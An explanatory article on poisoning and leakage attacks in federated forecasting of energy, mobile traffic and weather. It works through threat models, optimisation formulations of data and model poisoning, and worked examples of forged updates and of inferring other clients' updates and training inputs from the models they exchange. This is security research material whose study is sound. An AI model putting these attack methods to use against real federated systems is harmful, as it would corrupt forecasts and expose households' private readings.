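# Model Leakage and Model Poisoning in Federated Forecasting: Threat Models and Measured Damage

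## How separate data owners train one forecasting model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a coordinating server only the model's parameters, or the change in them. The server combines these model updates into a global model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted models to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without anyone collecting the messages and pictures.

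Half-hourly electricity readings can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they run. Because of this concern, *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) treats each building as a client. For mobile networks, the client is a base station, which records the traffic in its own cell. *Federated Weather Modeling on Sensor Data* (Chen and Long, 2026) makes each weather station a client, partly because a constant stream of raw measurements can overload small devices.

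Federated training keeps each client's records local, but it shares the model with clients and gives each of them some influence over it. Model leakage is the exposure of the global model, or of clients' updates, to someone who can exploit them. In model poisoning, a malicious client manipulates the update it sends to the server. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training data and then trains as the protocol prescribes. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) treats the two as separate attacks.

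### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, and most systems build on a rule called federated averaging, or FedAvg. At the start of round $t$, the server picks the clients that will take part and broadcasts the current global parameters, $w_t$, to them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The two networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 199,210 and 1,663,370 of them.

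Each client then trains locally. Starting from $w_t$, it takes a small batch $b$ of its own examples, computes the loss $\ell$ (a measure of how wrong the model is on that batch) and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The client works through all its batches, often several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. After the last epoch, client $k$ has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.

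Next comes the upload. The client can send the new parameters themselves or the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The choice makes no difference to the result, since the server knows $w_t$ and can turn one into the other. When all $K$ clients take part, the server averages what it has received:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples at client $k$ and $n$ is the total, so a client with twice the data counts twice. Because the weights add up to one, the same rule in terms of updates is

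$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Forecasting studies often take a plain mean instead of a weighted one. Sievers and colleagues do this, as do Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*. In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li have the server add the plain mean of the updates to the old model. The server then sends the resulting model to the parties to start the next round. According to *Demystifying the Effects of Non-Independence in Federated Learning* (2021), the loop runs until the model stops improving or the parties have used up a fixed communication budget.

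Averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged network was bad when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. In federated training, the server's broadcast gives all clients the same starting values in every round.

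The number of clients varies widely between applications. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. The "cross-device" setting has up to ten billion phones or sensors, each of which will probably take part only once. The "cross-silo" setting has 2 to 100 organisations or data centres, which can take part in every round. Forecasting experiments use numbers closer to the cross-silo setting. Zheng and Li use 100 base stations and run 100 rounds, with the server drawing 10 stations at random in each. Sievers and colleagues run three rounds with 20 buildings in clusters of two, so each building supplies half of its cluster's average.

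The smallest weather experiment has nine clients. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025) divided a map of European temperatures into a three-by-three grid and gave each client one tile. They describe the training schedule in two conflicting ways, as five rounds with two local epochs each and as ten rounds with ten local epochs each. The second fits the experiments better because some attacks begin only in round 5.

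### Which messages pass, and through whose hands

The messages follow a hub-and-spoke pattern. Clients exchange messages with the server and not with one another.

| Item | Who produces it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The client | Nobody; it stays with the client |
| Global model $w_t$ | The server | Every client selected for the round |
| Model update $\Delta_k$, or the parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ | Client $k$ | The server |
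| New global model $w_{t+1}$ | The server | The clients in the next broadcast |

In the basic protocol, the server handles every individual update, while a client handles its own update and the successive global models. Secure aggregation adds cryptography so that the server can read only the sum of the updates. In either case, the server has no access to the training data. This is the purpose of the design, but it also prevents the server from repeating a client's training to check whether an update is genuine. Sievers and colleagues point out that standard aggregation accepts updates without verifying their integrity.

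The broadcast may reach more people than the table lists. Zheng and Li expect a server with many clients to send the global model unencrypted, or encrypted with one key that all clients share, because encrypting it separately for each client would take too much computation. A malicious client could then obtain the global model in every round, even when the server had not selected that client.

### Forecasting as regression

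A forecasting model of this kind predicts a number from past values. Statisticians call this regression, as opposed to classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of categories.

The past values come from a sliding window. Suppose that $v_t$ is the traffic volume at a base station in hour $t$. Zheng and Li, like Zhang and colleagues, give the model two kinds of history: the most recent values, and values from the same point in earlier cycles. With hourly data and a daily cycle, a forecast for 18:00 on Tuesday might use the volumes at 15:00, 16:00 and 17:00 that day, together with those at 18:00 on Monday and Sunday. In general, with $p$ recent values, $q$ earlier cycles and a cycle length of $\varphi$,

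$$\hat{v}_t = f_w(v_{t-1}, \dots, v_{t-p},\; v_{t-\varphi}, \dots, v_{t-q\varphi})$$

where $f_w$ is the model with parameters $w$ and the hat marks a forecast. The window then slides forward by an hour and the measured volume at 18:00 turns into an input. Nobody has to label anything, because almost every hour in the archive supplies one training example with its correct answer.

The other two applications vary this scheme. Sievers and colleagues forecast electricity demand, solar generation and the difference between them for Australian households. Their inputs include temperature, humidity, wind, the time of day and whether it is a weekday. Chichifoi and colleagues forecast temperature maps. Their model takes the current map and the one from three hours ago, and predicts the map three hours ahead. Each map tile has 64 by 64 grid points, so one forecast consists of 4,096 numbers.

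Three measures of error recur in this literature. For $N$ forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ of true values $y_i$, the mean squared error and the mean absolute error are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

and the root mean squared error, RMSE, is the square root of the MSE. The root brings the figure back to the unit of the forecast. Without any attack, the temperature model of Chichifoi and colleagues has an MSE of 4.124 (in squared kelvins), an RMSE of 2.031 K and an MAE of 1.513 K.

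The RMSE exceeds the MAE here because squaring gives large misses extra weight. For example, four forecasts that are off by 1, 1, 1 and 9 have an MAE of 3, an MSE of 21 and an RMSE of about 4.6, and the one bad forecast accounts for nearly all of the MSE. The size of a miss matters for attacks because a forecast can be off by any amount, so the average error has no upper limit, whereas a classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%.

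Error figures show the damage from an attack only when they compare the same model on the same data with and without the attack. Zheng and Li report that the same method, with no attacker present, has an MSE of 0.0776 for voice calls in Milan and 4.7988 for internet traffic in Trentino. The second is about sixty times the first because the data differ, so the gap does not measure security. Percentage increases also depend on the error metric, since doubling the RMSE quadruples the MSE.

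### Clients whose data differ

The standard assumption in statistics is that data are independent and identically distributed (IID). In federated learning, this would mean that each client's records look like a random sample from the common pool, so the average loss on one client's data would, in expectation, equal the average loss on everyone's. McMahan and colleagues call the setting non-IID when this does not hold, and note that a client's own loss can then be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall loss.

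*Demystifying the Effects of Non-Independence in Federated Learning* expresses the same idea as drawing first a client $i$ and then an example $(x, y)$ from that client's distribution $P_i(x, y)$. The data are non-IID in the sense relevant here when $P_i$ differs between clients.

In federated forecasting, clients' data normally differ. A base station among offices peaks at a different hour from one in a suburb. A household whose members work at night has a different load curve from its neighbours, and a coastal weather region warms and cools more slowly than one far inland. Even honest clients therefore send the server updates that disagree, and Chen and Long warn that weighted averaging works less well when the disagreement is large. Chichifoi and colleagues argue that this disagreement also helps attackers, because the server cannot easily distinguish a manipulated client's update from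 one that reflects an unusual region.

### A round with ten clients and one parameter

The arithmetic of a round is easiest to follow in a model with a single parameter. Let ten clients share the model

$$\text{forecast} = w \times x$$

and let the input be $x = 1$ throughout. The true value of $w$ is 1, so the correct forecast is always 1. The global model currently has $w = 0.8$. It forecasts 0.8, misses by 0.2 and has an MSE of 0.04.

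The server broadcasts 0.8. Each honest client finds that its local optimum is 1 and moves halfway there, to 0.9. (This is what one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.25 does. The local loss is $(w-1)^2$, its gradient at 0.8 is $2(0.8-1) = -0.4$, and $-0.25 \times -0.4 = +0.1$.) Every client uploads an update of +0.1. The clients carry equal weight, one tenth each, and the server computes

$$w = 0.8 + \frac{10 \times 0.1}{10} = 0.9$$

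The new global model forecasts 0.9. Its MSE is $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$, a quarter of its previous value, and its RMSE and MAE are both 0.1. A second honest round would raise $w$ to 0.95 and lower the MSE to 0.0025.

All ten clients in this example have identical data, unlike any real set of base stations or buildings. In a non-IID version, five clients have their local optimum at 0.9 and five at 1.1. Each client starts at 0.8 and moves halfway to its optimum, so the first five upload +0.05 and the others +0.15. The mean is still +0.1 and the global parameter still moves to 0.9, but some of the honest updates the server receives are now three times as large as others.

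## How model poisoning is defined apart from data poisoning

All ten clients in that example trained honestly. To work out what happens when one does not, we first have to specify what the attacker wants, what it can see and what it can change. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe poisoning attacks on federated learning by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

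An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse on all inputs. A targeted attack changes the output only for chosen inputs, and the attacker may or may not care which wrong output results. Shejwalkar and colleagues had classifiers in mind, where a wrong output is a wrong category. In a forecast, the wrong output would be an error of a certain size or direction. An electricity trader might want demand forecasts to be 10% too low on winter evenings but accurate the rest of the time. Zheng and Li study untargeted attacks meant to raise the MSE on all traffic.

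Attackers differ in what they know about the global model and other clients' data. An attacker with "whitebox" knowledge sees the model's parameters and outputs, while one with "nobox" knowledge sees neither. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the data of the clients it has compromised, because reading everyone's data would be impractical.

Data poisoning and model poisoning differ in the attacker's capability. Shejwalkar and colleagues define a model poisoner as one who has broken into the client's device, while a data poisoner can reach only the client's training records. Either attacker might act once, before training starts (offline), or repeatedly during training (online).

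An attacker can corrupt data or rewrite model updates, can see the global model or not, and can act once or adapt during training, which makes eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of them practical: a data poisoner who never sees the global model and corrupts the records once, and a model poisoner who sees the model and adapts to it during training. They argue that anyone who has broken into a device can already see the model, and would rewrite the update rather than corrupt data because that does more harm.

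That argument assumes that an attacker can get the model only through a client's device. Zheng and Li expect that malicious clients can also pick up the server's broadcast. If so, a client's owner who cannot access the software but can warm a temperature sensor could follow the global model from round to round and adjust the false readings to it. Model leakage would then make it practical to combine data poisoning with knowledge of the model, which Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out.

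### Two optimisation problems

Zheng and Li write both attacks as optimisation problems. They define data poisoning for centralised training, where clients upload their traffic records and the server trains on the pooled data. They define model poisoning for federated averaging.

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Centralised, on pooled data | Federated averaging |
| Goal | Higher MSE on all traffic | Higher MSE on all traffic |
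| Knowledge | Its own data, and perhaps the type of network | Its own data and the global model |
| Capability | Shift its own data within a fixed bound, before training | Send any update, in every round for which the server selects it |

In the notation used so far, the data poisoner solves

$$\max_{\delta_x,\,\delta_y}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\lVert f_{\hat w}(x)-y\rVert_2^2$$

subject to

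$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\lVert f_w(x+\delta_x)-(y+\delta_y)\rVert_2^2 ,\qquad \lVert\delta_x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad \lVert\delta_y\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a window of past traffic volumes, $y$ is the volume that followed, and $D$ is a set of $|D|$ such examples. The attacker adds $\delta_x$ to the inputs and $\delta_y$ to the target of each example. The notation $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ means the sum of squared differences, which for a single forecast is the squared error. The notation $\arg\min_w$ means the parameters that minimize what follows, so $\hat w$ is the model trained on the altered data. The first line measures that model's error on the true data.

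The bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single value, and $\varepsilon$ limits that change. By default, Zheng and Li set $\varepsilon$ to 20% of the difference between the highest and lowest volumes in the attacker's data. At a base station whose traffic varies between 0 and 500 units, the attacker could change each value by up to 100 units.

The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses the training data and cannot choose $\hat w$ directly. Every new choice of data would require a new training run, so Zheng and Li use an approximation. The attacker trains stand-in models on its own records, the only ones it has. At each step it trains a copy of each stand-in a little further on altered examples and calculates how the error on the true data depends on the alterations. It then adjusts the alterations in the direction that raises the error and cuts back any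 that exceed $\varepsilon$. Only about 20% of the examples, chosen at random, carry their alterations at any one step, because the real server will also be training on honest clients' data.

When forecasting data is split into sliding windows, the same hour is the target of one example and an input of several others. Zheng and Li's formulation gives each example its own $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$, so the volume at 18:00 on Tuesday can be too high in one example and too low in the next. A single falsified traffic record would not produce these conflicting values.

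The model poisoner's problem has no training run inside it:

$$\max_{\tilde\Delta_k}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\lVert f_{w_{t+1}}(x)-y\rVert_2^2$$

subject to

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{|S_t|}\Big(\sum_{j\in S_t\setminus\tilde S_t}\Delta_j+\sum_{j\in\tilde S_t}\tilde\Delta_j\Big)$$

In round $t$, the server selects a set $S_t$ of $|S_t|$ clients. The malicious clients among them form the set $\tilde S_t$, and the honest ones form $S_t\setminus\tilde S_t$. $\Delta_j$ is an honest update, and $\tilde\Delta_j$ is a false one. The constraint is the averaging rule with some false updates in the sum. The attacker, client $k$, chooses its own update $\tilde\Delta_k$ directly.

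The attacker does not know the other clients' updates, so it can only estimate $w_{t+1}$. The problem as written also sets no limit on the size of $\tilde\Delta_k$. Squared error is unbounded, so for almost any harmful update, a larger one in the same direction does more harm, and the problem generally has no maximum. Only the server's checks or the attacker's wish to stay unnoticed limit the size of the update.

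### Which updates honest training can produce

To compare the two attacks fairly, we have to place both in federated learning. Let $T(w_t,\tilde D)$ be the parameters that a client obtains when it starts from $w_t$ and trains on the dataset $\tilde D$ exactly as the protocol prescribes. A data poisoner chooses $\tilde D$ and can therefore send only updates from the set

$$R_t=\{\,T(w_t,\tilde D)-w_t\ :\ \tilde D\ \text{is a dataset the attacker can pass off as its own}\,\}$$

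A model poisoner can send any vector with the right number of entries, including every vector in $R_t$. To send one from $R_t$, it only has to train on the corrupted data and upload the result, which is why *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the reduction of data poisoning to model poisoning trivial. The best model-poisoning attack is therefore at least as harmful as the best data-poisoning attack with the same knowledge and number of clients. How much more harmful it can be depends on how small $R_t$ is.

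Suppose that one of the ten clients in the one-parameter model lowers its targets by 20%, from 1 to 0.8, and then trains as prescribed. Its local optimum is now 0.8. The global parameter is also 0.8, so the gradient is zero and the client uploads an update of 0. The other nine upload +0.1 as before, and the server computes

$$w=0.8+\frac{9\times0.1+0}{10}=0.89$$

The MSE on the true targets is $(0.89-1)^2=0.0121$, which is 21% above the honest round's 0.01. The RMSE rises 10%, from 0.10 to 0.11.

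More training does not remove the error, because in each round $w$ moves halfway towards the average of the ten local optima, $(9\times1+0.8)/10=0.98$, and settles there. The forecasts stay 2% too low for as long as the attacker keeps using its false targets.

If the attacker can raise or lower its targets by at most 20% and leaves the inputs unchanged, its local optimum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Its update is half the distance from 0.8 to that optimum, so in this round it can only send updates from 0 to +0.2, whereas a model poisoner could send −5 or −5,000.

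In such a simple model, only the bound on the data limits what the data poisoner can send. Without it, a client that wanted to send −5 could set its targets to −9.2 and train honestly. But traffic volumes are never negative, so anyone who inspected the records would notice.

In other models, no dataset can produce certain updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function $\max(x,y)$, whose gradient with respect to either argument is always 0 or 1. A model poisoner can still put a gradient of 5 in its update.

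### When data can reproduce a false update

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions the gap closes. If an attacker can steer the global model to a chosen target by sending false gradients, there is also a dataset that brings the model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The reverse holds too. Their theorem requires the following:

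- Each client keeps a local model of its own next to the global one, and a penalty draws the two together. This is personalised federated learning, which approaches the ordinary kind as the penalty gets heavier.
- The loss is convex, which means roughly that it forms a single valley, and the learning rate is constant.
- A client that supplies enough honest data ends up with the local model it wants, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property local PAC* learning and prove it for linear and logistic regression.
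- The false gradients converge, so that after many rounds the attacker is sending practically the same one each time.

The proof works backwards from the final gradient the attacker wants. Farhadkhani and colleagues first look for a fixed local model that would make an otherwise honest client send that gradient. They then generate random inputs and use this model to compute the targets. A client that trains on enough of these examples learns the model, and so ends up sending nearly the gradient the attacker wants.

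The theorem concerns where training ends, not each update before that. The ten-client model shows the difference, although it is not personalised. Suppose one attacker wants to bring $w$ down to 0. It can send −4.5 in every round, which cancels the nine honest updates of +0.5 once $w$ is 0. The parameter then goes from 0.8 to 0.44 and 0.242. The attacker can instead set its targets to −9 and train honestly, which makes the average local optimum 0 and takes $w$ from 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.2. Both methods bring $w$ towards 0, but the attacker's first update is −4.5 with the false updates and −4.9 with the false targets. A false update that spoils the forecasts for one afternoon, before honest training repairs them, may have no counterpart in data.

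The false data may also have to be extreme. With 100 clients instead of ten, the attacker's target would have to be −99. Farhadkhani and colleagues find something similar for linear regression with a squared penalty. A single false example can move the global model anywhere, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of clients $N$ and its target in proportion to $N^2$. They concede that basic outlier detection could catch it. If the attacker uses inputs of normal size instead, the number of examples it needs grows with $N^2$.

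In an experiment with handwritten digits, one attacker joined ten honest clients that held 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. It achieved this with 2,000 false images, equal to 3.3% of the honest clients' total. Some of these images had pixel values outside the valid range, and an attack that used only valid values needed far more data.

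The theorem does not cover most of the models in federated forecasting. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that deep neural networks generally fail their condition, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function, so the parameters cannot be uniquely determined from data. They extend the result to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, provided the attacker can find inputs that produce the values it needs at that layer. Zheng and Li train every layer of a recurrent neural network to forecast traffic. Their attacker must also keep its data within $\varepsilon$, a limit the theorem does not include.

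Where the equivalence holds, known limits on defences against false gradients also apply to false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that with $F$ attackers among $N$ clients, no learning algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the average of the honest clients' models stays below $F/(N-F)$ times the largest distance between any two of those models. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the factor is a quarter. If the honest clients' models are all the same, the limit is zero, so the result matters most when clients' data differ.

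### The term from 2018 to 2025

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, defined model poisoning as an attack that corrupts the update the attacker sends, rather than the data. In earlier research on "Byzantine" participants, which may behave in any way, attackers could already send arbitrary gradients, usually to keep the model from becoming useful. Bhagoji and colleagues gave their attacker the narrower goal of making the global model misclassify a few chosen inputs while otherwise working well.

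Bhagoji and colleagues also compared the two attacks directly, using ten clients that trained a model to classify pictures of clothing. One client was an attacker that wanted a particular sandal classified as a sneaker. For data poisoning, the attacker added up to 1,000 copies of the picture with the false label to its training data and then trained normally. This did not change how the global model classified the sandal, because averaging with nine honest updates diluted the attacker's update. For model poisoning, the attacker enlarged its update to make up for the averaging, and the attack succeeded. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that model poisoning is much more effective, but they tested only one way of corrupting data and a goal that honest clients' training directly opposes.

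Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), divide poisoning attacks by the point of attack into model poisoning, data poisoning and a hybrid of both. They split model poisoning further by stage. An attacker can change the training itself, for example its learning rate, number of epochs or loss function. It can alter the result after training, for instance by reversing its sign. Or it can wait until the clients submit their updates and build a false one from the ones it eavesdrops on.

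In this scheme, the attack of Bhagoji and colleagues is a hybrid because it trains towards false labels and also manipulates the update. In their experiments, Zhang, Liu and colleagues count hybrids as data poisoning because both kinds of attack pursue targeted goals. Their later benchmark therefore reports the Bhagoji attack under data poisoning, although the paper it comes from set model poisoning apart from data poisoning. Anyone who compares "data poisoning" figures across papers has to check whether the attackers also enlarged their updates.

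Zhang, Liu and colleagues observe that model poisoning is mostly untargeted and data poisoning mostly targeted. This pattern describes the attacks they collected and is not part of either definition. Zheng and Li's data poisoner, for example, is untargeted.

### Borderline cases

Chichifoi and colleagues let malicious clients change the temperature maps that serve as training targets, and they call this data poisoning. The name fits the criterion of reachable updates as long as the clients otherwise train as prescribed. The attacker can either edit the stored maps or have the training program alter each map as it loads, and the update is the same. The two methods differ under the criterion of access, which Shejwalkar and colleagues use, because someone who can alter the training program has already broken into the device and could have sent any update. Such an experiment therefore shows what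 damage false targets can do, but not the most damage an intruder with that access could do.

The opposite mismatch occurs in mobile traffic forecasting, where the "fake traffic injection" attack by Zhang, Fang and colleagues is model poisoning, despite a name that suggests falsified data. The attacker sends the server crafted model parameters without training on any falsified traffic, so a defence that looks for implausible traffic records would not detect the attack.

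Free riders are harder to classify. They want the global model without doing the training or without contributing data, so they send an invented update that looks like the result of training. They act like model poisoners in that their update does not come from the prescribed training, but they do not intend harm. Whether they count as attackers depends on whether the definition includes a goal. The definition used here requires the participant to be malicious, so free riding is a separate problem.

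The server cannot tell a client's intent from its update. In the first round of the ten-client example, the client with lowered targets sends an update of 0, and the global parameter becomes 0.89. A free rider that returns the global model unchanged sends the same update and has the same effect. An honest client would also send 0 if it were in an unusual region where the local optimum really is 0.8, or if its faulty meter read 20% too low.

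Some of these clients can be told apart only in later rounds. At $w=0.89$, the client with lowered targets sends −0.045 and keeps pulling the parameter down, so the parameter settles at 0.98. The free rider sends 0 again, which slows the parameter's approach to 1 but does not change where it ends up. The client in the unusual region and the client with the faulty meter still send exactly what the data poisoner sends.

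If the server could demand proof that a client had trained correctly on a particular dataset, it could exclude free riders and any update outside $R_t$, but not data poisoners, because they did train correctly. Farhadkhani and colleagues explain that data poisoning is harder to detect because the attacker can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did the expected computation.

### How many attackers are realistic

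A threat model must also include the number of clients the attacker controls, and researchers disagree about what number is plausible. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that earlier studies of untargeted poisoning assumed 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. They point out that Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones.

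"Back to the Drawing Board" argues that an attacker could realistically compromise up to 0.1% of clients with data poisoning and 0.01% with model poisoning. The model poisoning figure is lower because breaking into devices is expensive. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked phones, or build one. It would then need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes, which happens often. Anyone with that much access to phones could earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might compromise a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server as well.

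With these shares of malicious clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues found plain averaging to be "highly robust". On a dataset of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. Model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%, which is hard to reconcile with "highly robust". They also call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. Their case is stronger when the server uses simple defences, because accuracy then fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of clients malicious.

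Part of the protection comes from random client selection. In their largest setting, the server draws at most 50 of 34,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, one of them takes part in only about one round in 200, so honest training has time to repair the damage. Zheng and Li make 20 of their 100 base stations malicious by default and select ten per round, so about nine rounds in ten include at least one attacker.

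Farhadkhani and colleagues replied in 2022 that false gradients are a realistic threat because an attacker can get the same result with false data, without breaking into anything. They add that anyone can open fake accounts on web platforms and feed them invented activity. Within the conditions of their theorem, this answers the objection that access is hard to gain. How many clients an attacker can have remains unsettled, since Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a commercial service keeps out mass fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues also report that capping each client's data is a highly effective defence against data poisoning, and such a cap would hinder an attack that needs very many false examples.

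Zhang, Liu and colleagues objected in 2025 that the earlier study had left the effect of larger groups of attackers unclear. They also described it as dealing only with model poisoning, although it also tested data poisoning. They made 10%, 20% and 48% of 50 clients malicious in a digit-recognition task. Raising the share from 10% to 48% lowered the model's accuracy by a further 15% under random false updates and 35% under updates with reversed signs. These shares were assumed, so the results are not evidence that attackers would ever be that numerous.

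Neither side's assumptions fit federated forecasting well. Percentages of 0.1% and 0.01% make sense for a system with very many small clients, such as a utility training on a million household meters, where they mean 1,000 and 100 meters. In a system with few clients, a single attacker is a much larger share: 1% of 100 base stations, 11% of nine weather regions, or half of a cluster of two buildings.

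Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning had no effect in systems with up to 100 clients, even with plain averaging. They consider model poisoning unlikely in these systems because the clients are organisations such as banks and hospitals, with contracts and professionally maintained software. An operator's own base stations might meet that description, but a household's energy controller does not, because its owner can open and modify it.

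## What an observer can learn from the exchanged models

Zheng and Li's model poisoner knows the global model but has to estimate what the other clients will send. The accuracy of that estimate depends on which messages the poisoner can read. Those messages also contain information about the records used to produce them, so a household that joins a forecasting system to keep its meter readings at home may still reveal some of them.

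### What writers mean by model leakage

"Model leakage" has no settled definition. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, use it for an adversary's access to the model during training, which they consider a precondition for recovering training data. In *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023), it means that a client passes the model to outsiders. This harms the model's owner, and the paper proposes hiding a different key in each client's copy so that the owner can identify the client that leaked it. In *Deep Leakage from Model in Federated Learning* (2022), private training data leaks from the model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classifies the inference of both data and local models as "model extraction".

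So far, model leakage has meant only the exposure of the model. Inferring private data from an exposed model is better called data leakage, since either can do harm without the other. A malicious base station needs the current global model to build a false update, whether or not it ever learns another station's traffic. A curious server may want a household's load curve without wanting to spoil the forecasts.

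### Who can read which messages

*Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (2024) lists the server, the clients and third parties on the communication channel as possible attackers. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) adds an intruder on a client's device.

| Observer | What it can read |
|---|---|
| Ordinary client | The global model, its own data and its own update |
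| Eavesdropper | Unencrypted messages between a client and the server |
| Intruder on a client's device | That client's update before encryption, and possibly the gradients during training |
| Honest-but-curious server | Every global model and, without secure aggregation, every update |
| Malicious server | The same, and it can alter the model that clients receive |

The server sends the global model to an ordinary client, so the client can inspect it without breaking into anything. *FedRight* (2023), a paper on protecting the copyright in such models, assumes that a malicious client also knows the loss function, the learning rate and the aggregation rule. A client that the server skips for a round still has an older version of the model. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* calls knowledge of some past or present state of the model "grey-box" and regards it as the most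 general case.

Whether a client uploads its full parameters or only the difference $\Delta_k$ makes no difference to the server, but it matters to an eavesdropper who taps only the line from client to server and doesn't know $w_t$. The full parameters give the eavesdropper a working model, while $\Delta_k$ is less useful until the eavesdropper also obtains $w_t$. *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025) analyses this kind of eavesdropper and considers, among other factors, how often the server selects the client.

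Encrypting the connection does not stop an intruder on the device from copying the update before it leaves. Wei and colleagues point out that such an intruder may even obtain the gradient of each individual example while the client trains. They assume the stored data is encrypted, since an intruder who could read it would not need to infer it.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and analyses what it receives. A malicious server also sends out altered models designed to make the clients' replies reveal more.

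### Subtracting one global model from the next

A client never receives another client's update, but it can work out part of what the others sent. Let $a_k = n_k/n$ be the weight of client $k$ in the average. Client $m$ knows $w_t$, $w_{t+1}$ and its own update $\Delta_m$. If it also knows its weight, it can rearrange the averaging rule:

$$\sum_{k\neq m} a_k\Delta_k = (w_{t+1}-w_t) - a_m\Delta_m$$

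The left side is the weighted sum of everyone else's updates. When the server takes a plain mean, each weight is one divided by the number of participants, so the client only needs to know how many participated.

In the ten-client example, the global parameter rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and each client sent +0.1. Any client can subtract its own contribution of 0.01 from the rise of 0.1 and conclude that the other nine together contributed 0.09, so their average update was +0.1. It cannot tell whether they all sent +0.1 or some sent more and others less.

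With two clients, that uncertainty disappears:

$$\Delta_{\text{other}} = \frac{(w_{t+1}-w_t)-a_m\Delta_m}{1-a_m}$$

Suppose two equally weighted clients start from a global parameter of 0.8 and have local optima at 0.9 and 1.1. They upload +0.05 and +0.15, and the global parameter moves to 0.9. The first client doubles the rise of 0.1, subtracts its own 0.05 and obtains 0.15, its partner's exact update. The two-building clusters that Sievers and colleagues use meet this condition, so either building could compute the other's update from successive global models. In a larger federation, attackers who control all participants but one can compute the remaining client's update in the same way.

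Wei and colleagues write that an intruder on a client can expose only that client's data, because clients do not share updates with one another. This is true of the per-example gradients they study, but the averaged model still gives each client a mixture of the others' updates. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) describes an attack on language models in which a malicious client tracks changes in the global model to try to recover other clients' text.

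The subtraction is exact only if the server applies the averaging rule without adding anything. Random noise in the global model would carry over into the result. The client must also have both models, so a client that misses a broadcast learns only the combined change over several rounds.

### From an update back to the data

A client's update is a function of its training data, and if the model is simple enough, an observer can reverse that function by hand. Take the model $\text{forecast} = wx+b$, with $w=0.8$ and $b=0$, and a client that trains on one record. Yesterday's consumption was $x=50$ and today's is $y=43$. The model forecasts 40, which is 3 too low. The gradient of the squared error is $2(40-43)=-6$ with respect to $b$, and $-6\times50=-300$ with respect to $w$. An observer who sees both gradients can divide −300 by −6 to get the input, 50. The observer can then compute the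 forecast, 40, and subtract half of −6 from it to get the target, 43.

The calculation no longer recovers an input when the batch contains another record. With $x=20$ and $y=17$, the second record has gradients of −2 and −40. The client averages the gradients over the batch and sends −4 and −170. Their ratio, 42.5, is a weighted average of the two inputs. The first input has three times the weight because the model's error on that record was three times as large.

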